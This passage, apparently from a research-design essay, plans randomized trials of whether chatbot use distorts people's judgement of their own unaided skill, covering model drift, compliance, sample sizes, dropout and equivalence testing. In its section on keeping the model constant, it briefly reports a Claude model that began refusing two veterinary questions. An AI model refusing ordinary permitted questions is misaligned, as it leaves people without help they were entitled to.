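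Researchers should draw the questions at random from errors in real workplace documents. If they choose the trickiest errors instead, participants will look overconfident, as people did in the experiment on film details.

### Keeping the chatbot the same

A chatbot can change during a trial. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

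Choosing a version that the company describes as fixed may not keep the model constant throughout the study. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports drift in a Claude model between June and August, although Anthropic's documentation says the company doesn't update models under an existing name. Over the same period, the model began refusing two veterinary questions.

The safest option is for researchers to run their own copy of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that such a copy is fixed by definition. Kirk and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-70B. However, participants may normally use a better model, and the results might not apply to that model.

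Researchers studying a company's model should give it the same few hundred prompts every week and record how often it is right and how much praise it gives. At first, they should run the prompts twice on the same day to measure how much the answers vary by chance. In earlier tests, repeating prompts to the same version of a model changed 2.8% of GPT-3.5's answers and 7.0% of GPT-4's, so a weekly change of 5% might be due to chance.

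### Who used what

Not all participants will follow the plan. Fang and colleagues asked participants to chat for at least five minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Researchers could use logs to measure these differences and how much of each finished text came from the chatbot.

Self-reports of AI use are a poor substitute for logs. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI for either two weeks or one day. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group reported using AI much less than the one-day group did. The usage logs showed no reliable difference between the groups, although only 326 people shared theirs.

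Even good usage logs can't establish the effect of a given amount of use. In Fang and colleagues' study, heavier users ended up lonelier, but they had chosen how much to chat. The main analysis should therefore compare participants by the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who skipped sessions.

AI use outside the trial is a bigger threat, because people in the groups without AI can open a chatbot at any time. Zhao and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that blocked 36 AI sites, and they checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. With an $80 bonus for complying, 81% of those who finished the two-week condition followed the rules. Researchers on a smaller budget could copy *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), which checked a random tenth of participants each week and contacted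 those who had fallen behind.

If a fifth of the active-practice group secretly used a chatbot as much as the assistant group did, a true effect of 3 points would be measured as 2.4. Detecting the smaller effect would take 56% more people.

Participants might also get outside help during the tests. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people online and found signs of AI-written answers from under 10% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. None of the 50 people on Prolific whom they asked not to use AI appeared to use it.

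Copying and pasting was the most reliable clue that someone had outside help, but it won't reveal a participant who reads a question to their phone and then clicks an option. A trial with multiple-choice tests would need other checks, such as watching a random tenth of the tests by video.

Paying people for accurate probabilities would give them more reason to look up answers, because someone who has looked up the answer can say "100%" and collect the full bonus. The bonus should therefore be small or limited to supervised tests.

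### Analysing the answers

For each answer, researchers subtract the outcome from the stated probability, so someone who says "80%" gets −0.2 if they are right and 0.8 if they are wrong. A mixed model then divides each difference, *d*, into parts:

*d*(*i*, *j*, *t*) = *μ*(*t*) + *θ*(*g*, *t*) + *u*(*i*) + *w*(*i*, *t*) + *v*(*j*) + *e*

Here *i* is the person, *j* the question, *t* the test and *g* the person's group. *μ* is the average bias in the active-practice group at each test, and *θ* is how much another group's average differs from it. Because people were assigned to groups at random, the model sets *θ* to zero in week 0. The trial was designed to measure *θ* for the ordinary-assistant group in week 10.

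The other terms keep the model's estimates from looking more precise than they are. Some people are always more confident than they should be (*u*), and some may become more or less so during the trial (*w*). Some questions mislead nearly everyone (*v*). The remaining variation is noise (*e*).

*Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that treating questions as a random sample, as one does with people, allows conclusions about all questions of that kind. Otherwise, the results strictly apply only to the questions in the test.

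More participants can't make up for too few questions. Suppose the assistant's effect differs from question to question with a standard deviation of 6 points, perhaps because the chatbot often explains commas but rarely explains tenses. If everyone answers the same 40 questions, this variation adds an uncertainty of 0.95 points (6/√40) to the estimated effect, however many people take part. With all 160 questions in rotation, it falls to 0.47 points. The statistical model would also need a term that lets the effect vary between questions.

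Metacognitive sensitivity should be a secondary outcome because Rahnev found that the measures of it that correct for performance give inconsistent results when the same person is retested. Forty answers from each person can still show whether a group has become worse at spotting its mistakes, but they are too few to judge any one person reliably.

### How many people

Suppose the smallest change worth detecting is 3 percentage points, or about one extra unexpected mistake in 33 answers. Assume that people get 60% of the questions right, and that their true biases have a standard deviation of 15 points. With *k* questions in a test, the variance of people's measured biases is

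*σ*² = 0.15² + 0.24/*k*

The 0.24 is the variance of a single outcome (0.6 × 0.4), and its share shrinks as the test gets longer. If each person's true bias stays the same apart from any effect of the trial, the correlation between two tests is

*ρ* = 0.15²/*σ*²

Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the number of people needed in each group when the analysis adjusts for the starting score:

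*n* = 2*σ*² × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − *ρ*²)/0.03²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With 40 questions, *σ*² is 0.0285 and *ρ* is 0.79, so each group needs about 187 people. With four questions, as in the month-long news study, *σ*² is 0.0825 and *ρ* is 0.27, and each group needs about 1,330.

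| Questions per test | People per group, stable biases | Same, but subtracting the first score from the last | People per group, drifting biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,330 | 2,093 | 1,396 |
| 20 | 346 | 419 | 499 |
| 40 | 187 | 209 | 373 |
| 100 | 80 | 84 | 292 |

The assumed spread seems about right. For a six-question test, the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.5 questions, and Maier and colleagues observed about 1.6 in their fractions experiment. Their participants, however, predicted a total instead of rating each answer. The 0.24 is approximate, and would be 0.28 for the writer in the first section and 0.12 for the colleague, because people who know which answers to doubt give less noisy results.

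The weakest assumption is about stability, the correlation between people's first and later scores. Walters and colleagues found an average of 0.50 across 464 such correlations from 20 health trials. *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* suggests that bias may be more stable than most test results because it partly resembles a questionnaire answer. But if the correlation between two 40-question tests were also 0.50, each group would need 373 people (last column of the table). A pilot study that tested 100 people twice, ten weeks apart, would be a cheap way to estimate the correlation.

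To have 187 people left in each group after 30% drop out, researchers need to recruit about 268 per group, or 1,340 in all. That dropout rate is realistic, since Zhao and colleagues lost 29% of participants in the five weeks between their first and last surveys, though Ibrahim and colleagues lost only 10–16% over three weeks.

Dropout can also bias the result. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 14% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks missed the survey at the end of that period, compared with 26% of the one-day group, perhaps because the one-day group's bonus was only $5.71. If the same rates applied here, and people who left either group were 10 points more overconfident than those who stayed, the difference in dropout alone would create a false effect of 1.2 points. Paying all groups the same bonus would help, and researchers should report how different the dropouts would have to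 be from those who stayed to overturn the result.

A trial of this size could also produce fairly good evidence of safety. If the assistant had no effect, the trial would have about a 75% chance of showing that any effect was smaller than 3 points in either direction. The trial would be less useful for comparing the assistants with each other. If praise accounted for only half of a 3-point effect, detecting its contribution would take about 750 people per group.

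### What the tests themselves do

Three rounds of unaided questions might remind people what they can't do alone, and so prevent the overconfidence the trial is meant to detect. French, Miles and colleagues (2021) warn in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* about measurements that resemble part of a treatment. Their example is a pedometer in a trial meant to get people walking more. If everyone wears one to count steps, the control group gets part of the treatment too, and the treatment looks less effective than it is.

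Researchers can check whether the earlier tests affect the results by randomly assigning some people in each group to take only the final test. This resembles the Solomon four-group design, which randomizes people both to a treatment and to having a first test. French and colleagues recommend that design only when there are several reasons to expect a problem. There is good reason to expect one here, because the tests give people practice working without AI.

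Suppose researchers recruit 60 extra people per group who skip the earlier tests, and 42 per group remain at the end. Across all five groups, the researchers could estimate the average effect of testing to within about 2.5 points. But their estimate of the assistant's effect among people who skipped the tests would be uncertain by about 7 points either way. They could show that testing changes people's self-assessment, but probably not whether it hides harm caused by the assistant.

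That brings the total to 1,640 people. Each would spend roughly ten hours on the trial, so paying them $12 an hour, the rate Ibrahim and colleagues paid, would cost about $200,000.

### Other designs

Researchers who can't afford such a trial have several alternatives, but each answers a somewhat different question.

| Design | What it identifies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | The effect on people whom an offer persuades to use the assistant | Very large samples if few accept |
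| Staggered rollout | The effect of starting earlier instead of later | No comparison group once everyone has started |
| A week without AI | What a break changes for current users | Doesn't show how they would be if they had never started |
| Switching within a person | What the assistant changes while people have it | Carry-over from one period distorts the next |
| Experience sampling | When and on which tasks self-assessment changes | Frequent questions may change the answers |

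In an encouragement design, researchers offer the assistant to a randomly chosen group and let people decide whether to use it. *The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) used this design in a free online programming course with 5,831 active students. Only 14.2% of those who were offered GPT-4 used it before the exam. At that rate, a 3-point effect on users would become a 0.4-point difference between the groups, and detecting it would take about 9,300 people per group, instead of the 187 needed if everyone offered the assistant used it.

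Estimating the effect on users also requires assumptions. *Generalized Encouragement-Based Instrumental Variables for Counterfactual Regression* (2024) notes that the design identifies a local effect, on people who use the tool because of the encouragement, and only if the encouragement doesn't deter anyone from using it. The offer must also affect outcomes only through use of the tool. That is doubtful in Nie and colleagues' course, where the offer reduced exam participation by 4.3 percentage points although few students took it up. In a study of self-assessment, the offer could likewise reduce the number of participants who take the tests.

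A staggered rollout suits an organization that plans to give everyone a chatbot. If a charity network draws lots for which offices get it first, the offices still waiting serve as the comparison group. Drawing lots gives much stronger evidence than letting people choose when to start, as the Chinese students in the homework study did. But colleagues influence each other, so randomizing offices requires more people than randomizing individuals. With 20 people per office and 5% of the variation in bias lying between offices, a simple comparison of early and late offices would need nearly twice as many.

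Taking AI away from participants is increasingly practical because so many people already use it. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to recruit their 625 participants. All of them were willing to stop for $40 a week, so the results may not apply to people who would refuse. Two weeks after the experiment, those who had given up AI for longer reported feeling more competent (by 0.18 standard deviations), though the difference was not significant when the break ended. Nobody tested their abilities, so it is unclear whether the feeling was accurate.

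An inexpensive first study of self-assessment could have participants stop using AI for a week and take an unaided test before and after. Researchers should make it easy for participants to withdraw, as *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) did in a four-day study of knowledge workers, because going without AI can be stressful for people with deadlines. The break also gives people unaided practice, so better calibration afterward wouldn't prove that AI had made it worse.

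A study that switches each person between using AI and not using it needs fewer participants, because each person serves as their own comparison. This design works well for measuring how much worse people do when the AI is taken away, but badly for measuring effects that carry over, since a month with a chatbot may still affect someone during the month without one.

People may also refuse to switch to working without AI. When METR repeated its experiment with programmers, 30–50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR notes that keeping each person in one condition throughout would reduce this bias in which tasks people submit, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise.

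Experience sampling means asking people short questions during their normal day. Zhao and colleagues used daily surveys to show that the gap in social contact between their groups widened over the two weeks, which a single survey at the end would have missed. Researchers could use a phone prompt to ask the charity worker, after a grant application, how likely it is that they could have written it as well alone. They could also add one unaided question a day to check these answers against, and 40 days of them would equal one full test. But a daily reminder to judge oneself honestly could also work as training, so it would be best to try this with only a random part of each group.

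## Telling harm from changes that only look like harm

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, take an unaided test before and after two months with a chatbot. On the first test, both get 70% of the answers right and are 75% confident on average. On the second, Ana gets only 60% right but is still 75% confident, while Ben again gets 70% right but is now 85% confident. Both have gone from 5 to 15 points overconfident. Ana has lost skill without noticing, while Ben is as good as before but thinks he has improved.

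Ana needs practice. If she only learned to give lower ratings, her bias would disappear, but she would still make more mistakes than before. Ben needs to see how he does on his own. Researchers who report only the change in bias can't tell which kind of help people need, so they should report accuracy and confidence separately as well.

They should also be cautious about diagnosing individuals. With 40 questions per test, luck typically moves a person's accuracy by about 10 percentage points from one test to the next, which is as much as Ana's decline. Average confidence is steadier, so a change like Ben's is easier to spot in one person than a change like Ana's. In the data Rahnev analysed, the agreement between one day's average confidence and another's was above 0.86, however few ratings he used.

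### False alarms

Researchers may create an apparent change by choosing people with extreme scores. Suppose the average person is 5 points overconfident, and people's biases on two tests correlate at 0.5. People picked because they were 15 points underconfident on the first test will average only 5 points underconfident on the second. Regression to the mean alone makes them look 10 points more sure of themselves. A randomly assigned comparison group would show the same shift.

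Harder questions can make a group look worse. In Stone and Opel's art-history experiment, the control group started out overconfident by 5 points on the easy slides and 19 on the hard ones. A study that used easy questions first and hard ones last could therefore report a 14-point rise in overconfidence among people who hadn't changed. Trattner similarly warns that a drop in scores between two sets of questions doesn't show that anyone lost skill unless the sets are equally difficult.

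Stone and Opel's control group got 75% of the easy slides right and 58% of the hard ones, but its average confidence fell only from about 80% to 77%. Losing skill makes every question harder, so Ana's confidence might have stayed at 75% no matter what had caused her to lose skill. The chatbot could have caused the loss without damaging her ability to notice it.

Large changes in calibration also happen without AI. In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) followed 37 engineering students in Tehran through a four-week statistics course. One group practised without a chatbot, one used a chatbot freely, and one learned to ask it for explanations and hints. Everyone took the quizzes and the final exam unaided. After each topic, students rated their understanding from 1 to 10. The researchers multiplied each rating by 10 and subtracted the student's quiz score.

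| Self-rating minus score | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | Topic 4 | Final exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | −7 | +2 | +17 | +8 |
| Free use | −15 | −5 | −14 | −8 |
| Guided use | −7 | −7 | −1 | +4 |

The group without a chatbot moved 24 points towards overconfidence between the second topic and the fourth. About 15 of those points came from lower quiz scores and 9 from higher self-ratings. If every student had used a chatbot, the same shift would have looked like strong evidence of harm. The students who used a chatbot freely stayed underconfident throughout.

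This study comes closer than the other studies so far to tracking calibration over repeated use, with and without a chatbot. But the groups had only 12 or 13 students each, and Amanlou and colleagues balanced them by hand instead of randomizing. They also moved four students between the chatbot groups based on how those students had used the chatbot. Also, a student who rates their understanding at 7 out of 10 isn't necessarily predicting a score of 70%.

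A loss of skill can also look like a loss of metacognitive sensitivity. Suppose someone takes a test of 100 questions with four options each. She knows 60 answers and guesses the other 40, getting 10 of those right. She always knows when she is guessing, so she gives her confidence as 100% for the answers she knows and 25% for the rest. Her sensitivity, measured as the area under the curve, is 0.93. If she forgets 20 of the answers and has to guess those too, her sensitivity falls to 0.86, although she still knows which answers are guesses.

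How confident people are overall can also affect the area. When Rahnev recoded people's ratings to be higher overall, the area rose by about half a standard deviation, so a change like Ben's might be mistaken for better self-monitoring.

People may also answer a different question from the one researchers meant to ask. Suppose everyone in a group knows they would score 60% on a writing test alone and 85% with the chatbot. If 40% of them take "How well do you write?" to include the chatbot, the average answer is 70%. The group then seems to overestimate its unaided ability by 10 points, even though each person accurately answered the question as they understood it.

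Asking people about both scores side by side should prevent most of this confusion, because people can hold separate views of themselves and the tool. In one of the event-planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues, people who began with more confidence in themselves wrote more complete plans, but people who began with more confidence in the AI did not. Questions about who contributed what are less reliable. In *The AI Memory Gap*, when people had used AI for only one of two steps, thinking of an idea or developing it, their confidence about where the idea came from was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

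When a company changes the model behind a chatbot, people's estimates of its accuracy can suddenly become outdated. If they have learned that it gets 70% of answers right and a new version gets 90%, they now underestimate it by 20 points. If the company moves them to a cheaper model that gets 55%, they overestimate it by 15. They may make bad decisions until they update their estimates, but they haven't become worse at judging their own abilities.

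Finally, heavy users may have been different from the start. Suppose they were 12 points overconfident before they ever used a chatbot, light users were 4 points overconfident, and neither group has changed since. A survey would show an 8-point gap, and readers might blame the chatbot for it.

The bias can also hide a real effect. The heaviest users in the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues already doubted themselves at the start, so a survey of similar people could miss a rise in confidence that chatbots had caused.

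### False reassurances

An average can hide large changes in opposite directions. If a chatbot makes half of its users 10 points more overconfident and the other half 10 points less, the average change is zero. The standard deviation of people's biases would rise from 15 points to about 18, but even a trial with 187 people per group could well miss that increase.

Researchers can look for such differences by grouping people by how they used the chatbot, but this can also mislead. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) tested players of a game scored in discs. In later unaided games, players who had used an AI assistant held an average of 0.25 more discs than players who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers split the AI users by how often they sent particular kinds of message, one subgroup differed reliably from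 the players without AI. That result is worth following up, but players chose their own messages, so the messages may not have caused the difference, and with many subgroups, one may stand out by chance.

The same increase in confidence can help underconfident people and harm others. Suppose half of a group starts out 15 points underconfident and the other half 5 points overconfident, and a chatbot makes everyone 10 points more confident without changing their skill. The underconfident half becomes more accurate, going from −15 to −5, while the overconfident half becomes less accurate, going from +5 to +15. The group's average bias goes from −5 to +5, which is the same distance from zero.

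Easy tests leave little room for overconfidence. Someone who is certain of every answer is overconfident by 40 points if 60% of the answers are right, but by only 4 points if 96% are. This will increasingly affect studies of how well people and chatbots perform together as chatbots get better, because people can hardly overestimate a nearly perfect score, even if they never check the chatbot's answers.

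Telling participants the right answers can also prevent the harm a study is meant to detect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants had several conversations with an assistant that was either always right or always wrong. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant ended up persuading them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. A study that included only the feedback condition would have suggested that people soon learn which assistants to trust. The fractions experiment gave all its participants this kind of feedback.

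### Reading a null result

A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the study was too small. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all relying on a non-significant result. Colombatto and colleagues concluded that AI advice did not affect people's calibration because a test of the difference gave *p* = 0.154, which is consistent with no effect but doesn't establish it.

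To show that an effect is too small to matter, researchers choose an equivalence margin, the largest effect they would ignore. They then check whether the effect's entire 90% confidence interval lies between minus and plus that margin. They use a 90% interval because the check amounts to two tests, one for ruling out increases larger than the margin and one for ruling out decreases larger than the margin, each with a 5% risk of error.

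The four possible results below assume a margin of 3 percentage points. "Planned" means a trial with 187 people per group, as in the design described earlier.

| Trial | Estimated rise in bias | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 0.5 | −1.3 to 2.3 | −1.6 to 2.6 | Any effect is too small to matter |
| Small | 0.5 | −4.4 to 5.4 | −5.4 to 6.4 | Inconclusive |
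| Very large | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.3 to 2.7 | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |
| Planned | 4.0 | 2.2 to 5.8 | 1.9 to 6.1 | There is an effect, but it may be too small to matter |

The planned trial and the small one could both find a non-significant rise of half a point, but only the planned trial's result would be reassuring. To show that an effect is large enough to matter, researchers need an interval that lies entirely above the margin. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, calls this a minimum-effect test. Passing it in the planned trial would require an estimate of about 5 points.

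The fractions experiment would not pass an equivalence test with a 3-point margin, because the 90% interval for the shift towards overestimation in the group with AI alone runs from about 1 to 12 percentage points.

The 12-point figure in the fractions experiment comes from the results, so the experiment did not show equivalence within a 12-point margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such figures as limits on how large an effect could be, not as evidence that the effect is negligible.

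Researchers who choose an equivalence margin after seeing the results can make almost any null result look like evidence of safety. *Replication of null results* re-examined 15 attempts to replicate null results in cancer biology. The original project had counted 11 of them as successes because their results were not significant. Fewer than half passed an equivalence test with any margin up to one standard deviation. For 11 to pass, the margin would have had to be more than two standard deviations.

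### Choosing the margin from decisions

Calibration matters because people use their confidence to decide what to do, so the margin should depend on the consequences of bad decisions. Suppose our charity worker can check a piece of work in 20 minutes, and checking always catches a mistake that would otherwise waste 100 minutes. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 20%, so the worker should check whenever they are less than 80% sure the work is correct.

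Overconfidence causes a bad decision only when the true chance of being right is below 80% and the worker thinks it is above. If the true chance is *p*, skipping the check then wastes 100 × (0.8 − *p*) minutes on average. If the worker's tasks are spread evenly between a 50% and a 100% chance of being right, and the worker overestimates every chance by *b*, then

average loss per task = 100 × *b*² minutes

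Over a thousand tasks, a person loses about 4 hours to a bias of 5 points and about 37 hours to a bias of 15 points. Underconfidence wastes just as much time in this example, because it leads to needless checks.

If the charity is willing to lose 8 hours per thousand tasks, it can tolerate a rise in overconfidence of about 7 points in someone who was perfectly calibrated. But someone who starts out 5 points overconfident, like Ana and Ben, would reach the 8-hour limit after a rise of only 3.5 points, so 3 points is a sensible margin for people like them.

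If mistakes and checks both cost ten times as much, the margin for Ana and Ben shrinks to about half a point. Researchers would need thousands of people per group to show that an effect was that small. For high-stakes work, requiring checks may be more practical than proving that people will know when to make them.

The same calculation works for deciding when to ask a colleague for help, where the downside of asking is the time it takes the colleague. Other decisions need their own figures. Koch cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. In such cases, the harm from overconfidence depends on how good the rejected advice was.

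Researchers could also measure how much confidence has to change before people behave differently. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a similar approach to back pain. On a 100-millimetre pain scale, researchers use 9 millimetres as the smallest difference that matters, because patients start to say they feel slightly better at that point. For calibration, the equivalent might be how much confidence has to rise before people start skipping checks they used to make.

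A chatbot's benefits may justify a wider margin. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* suggests asking how large a disadvantage would be acceptable given a new treatment's advantages. A charity that saves 100 hours with a chatbot might accept losing more than 8 hours to bad decisions, as long as its staff rarely have to work without it.

### Matching patterns to explanations

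Unless noted, the table below compares chatbot users with people who practised the same work without AI. "Unchanged" means the interval for the difference lies within the margin. Trattner applies the same rule to his own grid of outcomes and calls a result unresolved if its interval is too wide to fit any of them.

| Unaided accuracy | Confidence in unaided work | After people stop using the chatbot | Explanation favoured |
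|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | Stays too high until people practise or see their results | Lost skill that people haven't noticed, as with Ana |
| Falls | Falls by as much | Both recover with practice | Lost skill that people have noticed |
| Unchanged | Rises above accuracy | Stays high until people see many unaided results | Taking credit for the chatbot's work, or believing its praise, as may have happened with Ben |
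| Unchanged | Predictions rise above accuracy | Drops within the first few unaided questions | The chatbot made the work feel easy |
| Unchanged | Rises above accuracy | Fades even if people see no results | A passing mood, or a habit of giving high ratings |
| Unchanged | Rises from too low to about right | Lasts | Better self-assessment |
| Rises | Rises by as much | Both last | Learning |
| Unchanged | Falls below accuracy | Stays low while people avoid working alone | Discouraging comparison with the chatbot |
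| Unchanged | Predictions rise, but ratings of single answers don't | Predictions return to normal once the question clearly excludes the chatbot | People were rating their joint performance |
| Unchanged | Unchanged, but people misjudge the chatbot | No change in self-assessment | The model changed and people's trust didn't |
| Falls in every group | Falls by less in every group | No difference between groups | Harder questions |
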